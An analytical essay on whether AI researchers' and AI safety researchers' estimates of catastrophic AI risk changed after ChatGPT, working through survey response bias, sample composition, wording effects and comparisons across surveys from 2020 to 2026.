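The alarm grew in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes observers who had been more sceptical and now partly share the alarm. Much of the discussion concerned a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Most of the people Mother Jones quotes belong to a small community that was already worried about AI, so their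 growing alarm doesn't show what a typical conference author now thinks. Finding that out would require another round of the same survey.

December 2024 is the latest round that AI Impacts lists. Other researchers have surveyed experts since then, but with different questions and no earlier round for comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts, who answered in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing special is done to prevent it. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so these results are not necessarily more pessimistic than those of AI Impacts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in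 which 9.7% expected AI to have an extremely negative impact on humanity in the long run. That figure is the share of people who chose that answer, so it is not comparable to the 9% for "extremely bad" in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which is the average probability that respondents gave to that outcome.

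## Separating changed minds from changed samples

Machine learning researchers' average answers to the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment changed little after ChatGPT, but differences in who answered could have hidden a real fall. They could also have produced a fall on other questions without anyone changing their mind. Five checks help to tell these possibilities apart:

1. Compare the same kinds of people in both years.
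2. Split the change into a part that comes from different answers within each group and a part that comes from different group sizes.
3. Work out how different the people who didn't answer would have to be to alter the result.
4. Compare the wording and order of the questions and the way the researchers cleaned the data.
5. Look for people who answered both times.

The AI Impacts surveys are a good test case because the 2023 questions and anonymised answers are public. The same checks apply to surveys of AI safety researchers and to forecasting sites, whose users change over time.

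### The same venues

In 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR) to NeurIPS and ICML. It notes that AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of topics, so their authors might well see the risks differently.

Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the old venues, and Grace and colleagues found that their opinions appeared very similar to those of the full sample. In the preprint, they limit this claim to the questions they checked. In the published paper, they also write that authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions to each other. This is stronger evidence than similarity to the full sample, because the NeurIPS and ICML subset makes up more than half of that sample. If authors from the new venues had given a mean five points lower than the others, the full sample's mean would have been only 0.42 × 5 = 2.1 points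 below the subset's.

The check is still good enough to rule out the new venues as the main reason for the fall in "extremely bad" answers, from a mean of 14% to 9%. Suppose that NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 14%. The other 42% of respondents would then have averaged

(9 − 0.58 × 14) / 0.42 ≈ 2.1%.

In that case the subset's mean would be five points above the full sample's, and nobody would call those opinions very similar.

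The check leaves more doubt about the direct question on future AI advances, because the change was so small. If authors from the new venues had averaged two points higher than the others, the like-for-like change would be −0.3 points instead of +0.5. But both figures are well within the margin of error, so the conclusion stays the same.

Surveys that recruit from the same venues can still reach different people. Every year new students publish their first papers and other authors leave the field, and the newcomers may have different views. ChatGPT itself could have attracted enthusiasts, for example. Such an influx is unlikely to have affected the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published in 2022, since almost all of them must have written those papers before ChatGPT came out. It could more plausibly have affected the December 2024 survey, which went to people who had published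 in 2023.

### Changed answers and changed group sizes

Even within the same venues, the mix of respondents can change. If the respondents fall into groups, such as regions, a simple formula separates the effect of the mix from the effect of different answers:

total change = Σ (average *w* × change in *m*) + Σ (average *m* × change in *w*)

Here *w* is the share of respondents who belong to a group, written as a fraction, and *m* is that group's mean answer. "Average" means halfway between the values in the two surveys, and "change" means the later value minus the earlier one. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all groups. The first sum is the part of the change that comes from different answers within groups, and the second is the composition effect. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition. It leaves no remainder, because for each group

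*w*₂*m*₂ − *w*₁*m*₁ = ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂)(*m*₂ − *m*₁) + ½(*m*₁ + *m*₂)(*w*₂ − *w*₁).

Dividing respondents by the region where they studied as undergraduates helps separate changed minds from changed samples. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 10% among people who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. If the share who had studied in Asia had grown between surveys, the average could have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

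The formula requires each region's mean and share, but their appendix gives only medians, so the regional figures in this table are invented. They produce the actual overall means for the general question, though many other sets of figures would too.

| | Share in 2022 | Share in 2023 | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in Asia (invented) | 30% | 50% | 22% | 20% |
| Studied elsewhere (invented) | 70% | 50% | 13% | 12.4% |
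| Everyone (actual means) | 100% | 100% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

The part that comes from different answers is

0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−0.6) = −1.16 points,

and the composition effect is

21 × 0.2 + 12.7 × (−0.2) = +1.66 points.

Together they add up to +0.5 points, the change the surveys measured. In this example, both groups became less worried, but the overall mean rose because the more worried group made up a larger share of the sample.

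The sample would have to change enormously to hide a large fall in this way. With two groups, the composition effect is the difference between their means multiplied by the change in one group's share. The difference in the example is 8.3 points, so the Asian share would have to grow by 36 percentage points in fourteen months to offset a three-point fall. Region is also a poor explanation for the fall in "extremely bad" answers, because the 2023 median for that outcome was 5% in every region that Grace and colleagues list, although the regional means could still have differed.

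The formula works for threshold shares, such as the percentage of people who answer 10% or more, because a share is the mean of a list of zeros and ones. The published medians can't be used in it, since the median of a whole sample is not a weighted average of its groups' medians.

It is safest to group respondents by characteristics that ChatGPT couldn't have altered, such as where they studied or when they started their PhD. Grouping them by how much they had thought about the social impacts of advanced AI could mislead. Those who had thought a lot gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but ChatGPT may have made people think about the subject. If someone who had barely considered it in 2022 spent the next year reading about it and became alarmed, the formula would count part of that change of mind as a composition effect.

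The formula can correct only for recorded characteristics. Two people who studied in the same country and started their PhDs in the same year can still disagree about AI, and one of them may be much more likely to answer a survey.

### People who did not answer

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 20% for the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Response rates this low can come with a large bias, even though, as AI Impacts correctly points out, they are normal for long lists of invitations.

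The size of the bias depends on two things:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

If the 2023 respondents averaged 16.2% and the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 8.2%, the bias would be 0.85 × 8 = 6.8 points, and the true mean would be 9.4%. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is an extreme case of self-selection. Its mean was 50.5%, though self-selection was probably not the only reason.

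If the eight-point difference had been the same in 2022, when the response rate was 17%, the bias would have been 6.64 points. It would have grown by only 0.16 points by 2023, so the survey would have badly overstated the risk estimates in both years but still measured the trend almost correctly. When the response rate fell to 10% in December 2024, the bias would have grown by another 0.4 points.

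If the bias changes, it distorts both the level and the trend. Suppose the difference between respondents and non-respondents had grown from eight to eleven points between 2022 and 2023. The bias would have risen by about 2.7 points, enough to hide a real fall of the same size. The survey's critics could be right that its averages are too high, but a constant bias would not affect whether estimates fell. The measured trend also depends on whether non-respondents became a different group after ChatGPT.

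The critics' main worry is that unconcerned researchers avoid the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

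Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior researchers and people who are keen to be heard.

Some evidence supports her guess about junior researchers. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and those in industry were 61% as likely. But seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, and people in industry and academia gave the same median answer to the direct questions. People in Asia were also slightly less likely to respond. If they resemble the respondents who studied in Asia, their lower response rate would make the survey's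 estimates too low.

These comparisons make a large bias from career or region unlikely. They can't detect a bias from researchers' opinions about extinction risk, which is what worries Dietterich, because public records don't show those opinions. AI Impacts has several replies, some more convincing than others.

AI Impacts first points out that its 2023 invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", so most people had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Dietterich, however, compared the questions with those of previous years, so he evidently knew the survey already. People who discover the topic only after opening the questionnaire can't cause much bias, because only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk at zero, including them would lower the 2023 mean only from 16.2% to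 about 13.8% (0.85 × 16.2).

The second reply is that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the later questions annoyed them. This is strong evidence that dropouts didn't skew the 2023 averages much, but they could still have skewed the comparison with 2022, when only 73% finished.

AI Impacts also points out that the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 5% even among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of advanced AI. These people are unlikely to have taken part because of a special interest in the danger, so enthusiasts can't explain why the median is that high. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal". But this comparison can't detect informed sceptics who don't take the survey. Dietterich, for example, has clearly thought about the subject, so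 his absence wouldn't change the median among people who haven't.

The most direct evidence comes from 2024, when AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link to explain why. It counted only twelve people who did. Two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as advocacy for slowing AI down, or attention going to long-term risks instead of existing problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands is a tiny sample, and people too busy for the survey were probably also too busy to explain that. Grace suggests that objections like those two might account for about a tenth of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely.

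It is possible to work out what that would mean. Suppose that a tenth of the people who didn't answer in 2023 objected to the survey and would have put the risk at zero, and that the other non-respondents had the same views as the respondents. The true mean would then be

0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 0.9 × 16.2 ≈ 14.8%.

If nobody had stayed away for this reason in 2022, the average would have fallen from 15.7% to 14.8% instead of rising to 16.2%. That fall of 0.9 points would still be small. A fall of several points could have been hidden only if there were far more objectors than AI Impacts' evidence suggests, or large differences of opinion among the people who didn't have time.

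The bias may have changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The survey had become better known, and the controversy over AI risk in 2023 could have attracted worried researchers or put off irritated ones. The 2022 invitations also linked to a page about the 2016 survey that didn't mention extinction, while one of the links in the 2023 invitations went to the 2022 results, which did. AI Impacts doubts that this mattered much, because extinction appears well down the results page.

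On the other hand, the same sorts of researchers seem to tend to ignore these surveys, whatever is in the news. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower scores on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output and citations. AI Impacts found a similar pattern four years later. This is evidence that the bias is fairly steady, but only modest evidence, because opinions could have changed within those groups.

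### Wording, order and data cleaning

AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those in the earlier surveys, and the two direct questions from 2022 kept their wording. But the proportions of people who saw each version changed, so combining the answers to different versions can be misleading.

In 2022, the combined mean for the general question and the control question was 18.2%. The combined mean was 16.6% in 2023 and 18.2% in December 2024, but those figures also include a new version of the question limited to the next hundred years. Someone who compared only the combined means would conclude that researchers became less worried after ChatGPT and then returned to their earlier level of worry.

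Most of that apparent fall comes from the mix of questions. The formula for regions also works for question versions, and this time the published figures are enough. Leaving out the new version, which has no counterpart in 2022, the combined mean fell from 18.2% to 17.3%. The general question's share of the answers rose from 48% to 67%, and that question gets lower estimates. The two parts are

0.573 × 0.5 + 0.427 × (−1.1) ≈ −0.2 points from different answers,

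15.95 × 0.187 + 19.95 × (−0.187) ≈ −0.7 points from the mix of questions.

So about four-fifths of the fall would have appeared even if the answers to each question had stayed the same.

When researchers want to change a question, they can give the old and new wordings to random halves of the sample. In 2023, Grace and colleagues did this with the question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half the respondents saw an additional example about bias in AI systems. The answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, so it was reasonable to combine them and compare the result with earlier years.

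A change in wording can't explain a change in forecasts if it should have pushed them the other way. In 2016, researchers estimated when various AI achievements would become feasible. Zhang and colleagues later asked when someone would achieve them and make them public, which should give later dates because this can't happen before they are feasible. Yet the forecast date for an AI system writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved almost 25 years closer, so the new wording can't be the reason. Similarly, if a survey of AI risk switched from "extinction or disempowerment" to extinction alone, the narrower wording could explain a fall in the average estimate but not a rise.

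Question order is harder to compare across years, but the 2023 data allow a partial test. AI Impacts reports that a randomly chosen half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Anyone with the anonymised data can compare that half's later answers with the other half's. If they differ, the half that didn't see the list is the better match for the 2022 survey. Otherwise, the list probably didn't affect the comparison between the two years.

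Data cleaning can also shift forecasts slightly. Some respondents wrote a year when the question asked for a number of years, and others gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. Grace and colleagues corrected or removed such answers. They also recorded "<20" as 20 and replaced "never" with 100 million years. After they improved the cleaning and changed some code, the 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2060, though no respondent had changed an answer.

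The method for combining answers matters more. AI Impacts gets 2061 from the 2016 survey by averaging the respondents' probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, took the median of the curves' parameters, and got 2058. That three-year gap is larger than the difference between many pairs of surveys, so it is important to process both surveys in a comparison the same way. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents an analysis by Tom Adamczewski, who also published his code, so others can test whether a result depends on such choices.

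Risk estimates are less sensitive to these problems because each answer is a single percentage that needs no curve fitting, but errors still happen. According to one table in the preprint's appendix, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the impacts of advanced AI gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability above 10%. Another table gives 5% as the median for respondents who had thought more about the subject. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median can't be 5%, so one of the figures must be wrong unless the tables define the group differently. It would be better to recalculate the 71% figure from the original answers before using it in a decomposition.

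### People who answered twice

None of these checks can count how many people lowered their estimates, which takes two answers from the same person.

Some people have probably answered the AI Impacts survey more than once already. Suppose half of the 738 respondents from 2022 published again that year at one of the six venues, and 15% of those answered in 2023. That would be about 55 people. Because AI Impacts assigned the direct questions at random, only about eight of them would have seen the same version both times, but about 40 would have answered the question on long-run impact twice. That is the question whose average fell, so even 40 pairs of answers would be interesting. The figure of one half is only a guess. AI Impacts also promised respondents that the results would be anonymous, so it may not be able or willing to match their answers across years.

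In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies (24%) and matched 49 of them to usable earlier answers. As far as they knew, no one had previously gone back to the same respondents for forecasts of AI progress.

The matched group's forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while the full 2016 sample and the new 2019 sample gave dates only two years apart, 2058 and 2060. Using a new sample seems to have hidden a change of mind, though there are two other explanations. The matched group was small, and its fourteen-year shift was not statistically significant. The new sample also received an easier definition, under which machines needed to do only almost all economically relevant tasks, while the matched group kept the original definition of every task. Since an easier goal should have an earlier date,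 the new sample's similar date may mean that those researchers had become less optimistic about progress too.

Only 14% of the people who came back had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect advanced AI sooner. This difference can't explain the shift within the matched group, since its members were the same both times, but the people who dropped out may not have shifted in the same way.

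The study is a good model because Zhang and colleagues asked the returning group the original question and surveyed a new sample at the same time, so readers can compare the two groups. It doesn't measure reactions to ChatGPT, which came out three years later. It also doesn't show whether individual researchers had changed their views of the danger, because the analysis of the question on long-run impact combined both groups.

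A similar study could still return to the people who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2022, before ChatGPT. At the rates Zhang and colleagues achieved, it would reach about 100 to 175 of the 738, including 43 to 74 who had answered one of the direct questions. That is too few to estimate the average change precisely. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7 and the usual spread, the margin of error for it would be four or five points, no better than that of the existing comparison of 2022 and 2023.

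If 20 out of 60 people had lowered their estimates, the share would be 33%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That figure would be rough, but it would be enough to tell whether lowered estimates were rare, fairly common or the norm.

A count of people who lowered their estimates could include some who hadn't changed their minds, because people who make a quick guess won't always make the same guess again. Someone who answers 10% one year and 5% another may hold the same view as before. People who gave unusually high answers the first time will also tend to give lower ones the second time, because some of the high answers were partly due to chance. Researchers could estimate the size of these effects by asking a separate group twice within a few weeks, when few people will have had a reason to reconsider. If 20% of that group gave a lower answer the second time, and 33%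 of the main group did so over several years, the share who really revised their estimates downward would probably be far smaller than 33%. It would also help to report how many people raised their estimates, since random variation should produce changes in both directions.

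## AI safety researchers: surveys from 2021 to 2026

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers the same question before and after ChatGPT. Such a survey would be useful because these researchers think about AI disasters for a living, so they are less likely than machine learning authors to answer with a quick guess. The existing surveys, which date from 2020 to 2026, are compatible with a modest fall in the average risk estimate, no change, or a rise. A large fall among people who still work on AI safety looks unlikely, but researchers who stopped worrying may have left the field and so be missing from later surveys.

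### Two early surveys with very different answers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university research groups passed the survey on to their colleagues. He got 44 replies (38%).

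Both questions were about the chance that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for this happening because of too little technical AI safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for it happening because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

Respondents interpreted these questions differently. One answered 50% to the question about intentions, but noted that the wording also seemed to cover futures in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, and that a narrower reading would put their answer closer to 15%. Bensinger later said he would count losing a tenth of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves that term for losing most of it.

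In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim similar to his survey question about too little research. In the survey, only 11 of 19 (58%) did. He suspected that researchers had partly changed their minds since 2017, but nobody had measured their opinions then, so his prediction may already have been wrong in 2017.

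Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had run a larger survey nine months earlier, in August 2020, and published a summary in 2021. They invited 135 researchers from a wider range of safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). The survey included a question about the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, although AI Impacts lists it only as a survey of disaster scenarios. One of the people who ran it later gave the results in an online discussion. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, they were 5% and 12%. The two baselines from before ChatGPT therefore have means up to 17 points apart.

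The gap is odd because the 2020 question covered more kinds of disaster, so its answers should have been higher, if anything. It included deliberate misuse of AI and wars that AI had made worse, whereas Bensinger's question about intentions covered only systems that don't do what their deployers want.

One reason they weren't is that MIRI's researchers were much more pessimistic than everyone else. Of the people who named their employer, 5 out of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 out of 43 in the earlier one. Those five gave a mean of 80% on the question about intentions. Without them, the overall mean would have been about

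(44 × 40 − 5 × 80) / 39 ≈ 35%.

The answer format probably affected the results too. Bensinger let people type any number, but the 2020 survey had a list of options that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. As Bensinger pointed out, such a list makes low answers seem normal. His own survey could have pushed answers upward, because many respondents knew that he considered the risk high, and some had followed an online argument in which he had just said so.

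Some people may also have been reluctant to admit how worried they were. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about answering around 65% in the 2020 survey, even though he believed it was anonymous, because he expected respected colleagues to say 10%. If high estimates became more socially acceptable after the open letters of 2023, stated probabilities could have risen without anyone becoming more worried.

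### Most respondents had already lowered one estimate

In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for one scenario since their first year in the field. In that scenario, made famous by Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. This is the closest figure to a count of downward revisions among safety researchers, but the survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

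The survey doesn't show that 69% of respondents had come to think a catastrophe less likely. It asked how likely each scenario was, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, so the probabilities had to add up to 100%. Researchers had described most of the alternatives only in the previous four years or so. Someone who once gave the *Superintelligence* scenario 80% would naturally give it less after reading about four others, even if they now thought a catastrophe more likely overall. Clarke and his co-authors similarly note that respondents may just have come to expect other disasters to happen first.

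The figure also relies on people's memories of their first year in the field. But it suggests that safety researchers are willing to revise their views of how a disaster would happen, so they may have rethought a lot even if their overall risk estimates stayed stable.

### The years around ChatGPT's release

The best-timed baseline is a survey from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* reports that the think tank contacted 229 people with knowledge of AI governance and received 107 responses (47%). Rethink Priorities asked them how high they thought the risk of existential catastrophe from AI was, but the announcement doesn't include the answers. They are in a separate summary, and Rethink Priorities expects readers to follow its policy on sharing the information. A repeat survey of this community should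 start with those 107 people.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events for people trying to do the most good, had a good opportunity for an early follow-up survey at a summit planned for early 2023. CEA's announcement, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, describes a meeting of about 160 professionals working to reduce existential risks. No survey of the attendees seems to have been published, so there is nothing to compare directly with the 2026 summit.

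In April 2023, *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) asked 23 employees of Conjecture, a company working on AI safety, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment. The median estimate was 70% (mean 59%) when the cause was human inability to control AI, and 80% (mean 71%) when misuse also counted. Sala took the control question almost word for word from AI Impacts, so wording can't explain why the median among machine learning researchers that year was only 10%. The two groups can therefore be compared fairly, but the survey can't show whether Conjecture's staff had changed their estimates, because they had given no earlier answers.

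A commenter on Conjecture's survey results thought the numbers would look much the same whatever the real danger was, because Conjecture's founder expected disaster and organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. The commenter added that similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers the largest survey from these years, which about 125 alignment researchers answered in spring 2024. They generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment, and about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. These views suggest that ChatGPT had not reassured the field. But the survey focused on other topics than risk estimates. Its main results don't include a probability of catastrophe, and a researcher could hold both views with an estimate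 of 10% or 60%.

### The summit survey of February 2026

Before CEA's 2026 summit, attendees answered a survey that asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. Nine people (15%) answered 70% or more, and nobody answered below 5%.

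The question didn't mention AI. Most attendees probably had it in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing the outcome, and other causes an independent 5%, should answer

1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%.

Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

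The table shows how differently the surveys defined the outcome. The means and medians are for probabilities at any time in the future unless the outcome includes a deadline.

| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse and war | 10% | 23% |
| Same survey | 75 | The same within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
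| Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse through too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Same survey | 44 | Future drastically worse through AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Sala, April 2023 | up to 23 | Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | 70% | 59% |
| Same survey | up to 23 | Extinction or disempowerment through AI in general | 80% | 71% |
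| Summit, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

### A fall, a rise or no change

Whether the average rose or fell depends on the baseline. The summit's mean is about six points lower than the mean for Bensinger's question about intentions, four points higher than the mean for his question about too little research, and eleven points higher than the mean in the 2020 survey.

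Chance could account for some of these differences. The standard deviation at the summit was 24.2 points. If the answers to Bensinger's question about intentions varied as widely, the 95% interval for the six-point fall is

−6 ± 1.96 × 24.2 × √(1/59 + 1/44) ≈ −6 ± 9,

or from about −15 to +3 points. On the same assumption, the interval is −5 to +13 for his question about too little research and +3 to +19 for the 2020 survey. Only the last interval excludes zero, but that survey was the one with the list of mostly low options. These intervals also treat each group as a random sample, which none of them was.

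The answers of the five MIRI researchers could explain the whole apparent fall. Without them, the mean for Bensinger's question about intentions is 35%, close to the summit's 34%. Removing MIRI researchers from only one of the two groups may be unfair, because some MIRI staff could have been at the summit too, but it shows that five respondents can account for a six-point change.

The deadline also complicates the comparison. In 2020, limiting the question to 50 years almost halved the mean, so respondents evidently expected much of the risk to come later. If Bensinger's respondents had thought a quarter of the risk would come after 2100, their mean for the risk before 2100 would have been 30%, not 40%, and the six-point fall would become a four-point rise. But the summit's question included causes other than AI, which would make a rise look larger or hide a small fall.

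Of the surveys done before ChatGPT, the 2020 survey is probably the closest match to the summit survey in the range of disasters covered, and Bensinger's survey in answer format. Neither comparison is good enough to detect a change of five or ten points, because two surveys of overlapping groups, taken nine months apart and both before ChatGPT, had means 17 points apart.

A large fall is harder to reconcile with the figures. If the typical estimate had halved since 2021, Bensinger's 40% would have become 20%, and the 23% from 2020 would have become less than 12%. The summit's mean was 34%, so a general halving would be plausible only if its attendees were much more worried than the earlier surveys' respondents were by then.

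Shorter timelines may have kept estimates up. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation.

### Wanting less money for a problem is not the same as fearing it less

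One result from the summit looks like evidence of reassurance about AI risk. Attendees, who worry about AI more than almost anyone, rated whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The mean for takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, a slight lean towards fewer resources.

The lean towards fewer resources is too small to rely on. If the standard deviation was about one point on the scale, the confidence interval is roughly −0.4 to +0.1, which includes zero. The lean also came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources.

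Even a clear preference for spending less would not be a lower probability. The question was about changes from current spending, and the best use of extra money depends on what it can achieve as well as on how likely the disaster is. Suppose someone puts takeover by misaligned AI at 20% and takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent dictatorship, at 10%. She thinks an extra $10 million would reduce the first probability by a thousandth of its value, because many people are already working on it, but would reduce the second by a hundredth. The money would prevent

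0.001 × 20 = 0.02 points of risk from misaligned AI, or

0.01 × 10 = 0.10 points of risk from human takeover.

She should move money towards preventing human takeover even though she thinks such a takeover is half as likely. Attendees did favour preventing human takeover most, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted to devote more or much more to it. One wrote that all of the problems deserved far more support and that their answers mainly reflected which problems were most neglected.

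Giving alignment work low priority can be a sign of pessimism. One attendee wanted much more effort to go into slowing or pausing AI because they thought the full-speed alternatives were so fragile. When asked to pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, fewer than chose several kinds of policy and advocacy work. Some who didn't choose it may have thought the technical problem was nearly solved, and others that nobody would solve it in time, but the results don't distinguish between these views.

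### Who joins the field and who leaves

Surveys of machine learning researchers may miss unconcerned people who choose not to respond. In AI safety, the selection starts much earlier, because people who dismiss AI risk rarely make the field their career. One reader of the summit results pointed out that people who care about AI's present harms but think AGI is far off often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such an event.

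This selection probably doesn't stay constant, because new information changes who wants to work in the field. Imagine 100 safety researchers who all put the risk at 30%. Language models reassure 40 of them, who go down to 10%, and 20 of those 40 leave for other work. Meanwhile, 40 newcomers join because recent progress alarmed them, each with an estimate of 40%. The field's mean is now

(60 × 30 + 20 × 10 + 40 × 40) / 120 = 30%.

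A survey of current members would find no change, even though 40 of the original 100 researchers had cut their estimates by two-thirds. If asked whether they had ever lowered their estimates, only 20 of the 120 current members would say yes. A survey of all 100 original researchers would find a mean of 22% and count all 40 revisions. The composition effect is extreme here because changing one's mind is itself a reason to leave the group.

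There is good evidence that many people joined the field between 2021 and 2024. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey had been in the field for two years or more by spring 2024, so most had arrived since spring 2022, many of them after ChatGPT's release. AE Studio recruited nearly all of its respondents through posts on two online forums, which may have over-represented newcomers. But even if the true share of newcomers was much lower, a 2024 survey of the field would have reached many people who were not yet in it in 2021.

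Much less is known about who left. No published survey seems to have followed former safety researchers, so the number who left because they had become less worried could be tiny or substantial. Some may have left in despair or gone into politics, which would remove high estimates instead of low ones. People still in the field could also be missing from a survey like the summit's because they lost interest in existential risk and stopped attending events about it, or because they were no longer invited.

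### The dispute over the summit's sample

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the summit represented only one cluster of opinion. In his view, the organisers invited people partly for agreeing with the ideas of a circle around effective altruism and a few research centres, had them read memos by some of its most prominent members, polled them, and presented the results as what leading thinkers believed. He guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

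The organisers conceded that the summit selected for people with this outlook, which they considered fair for an event about existential risk. They also agreed that the agenda and some popular memos emphasised human takeover, and that some people had read them before answering. But they thought Kulveit exaggerated the effect. They had highlighted some memos at first, but then ranked them by attendees' votes. They also thought that many attendees had probably formed their views long before, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

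Their reply is more convincing for the probabilities than for the priorities. A few memos about dictatorship could easily persuade someone to rate it as neglected. Kulveit also found the priorities question confusing, since some people might have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. The same memos are less likely to have moved many people's estimates of extinction or disempowerment by ten points, although some people may have started to count a permanent dictatorship as disempowerment.

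The choice of guests is a bigger problem for the probabilities and could bias them in either direction. Another commenter named five groups he considered distinct from the summit's main cluster, including MIRI, the campaign group Pause AI and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. More people from MIRI or Pause AI would probably have raised the average, and more academics would have lowered it.

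Suppose the summit's cluster makes up 30% of the people in the field, which is not quite what Kulveit meant. If everyone else averaged 20%, the overall mean would be 0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 20 ≈ 24%. If they averaged 50%, it would be about 45%. That range includes both a large fall and a rise from Bensinger's 40%, so the summit's figures don't show whether the field's overall mean fell or rose. They would be more useful as a baseline if the organisers asked the same 59 people the same question again.

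## Superforecasters and expert panels asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked the same people for a second forecast about AI. In April and May 2023, it recorded how 22 participants revised their AI risk estimates over eight weeks. In spring 2026, it repeated a question about AI's impact on society that panelists had answered nine months earlier. But both exercises started after ChatGPT's release. The institute's pre-release evidence comes from XPT, and it doesn't seem to have asked that tournament's forecasters for their risk estimates again.

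### The baseline from 2022
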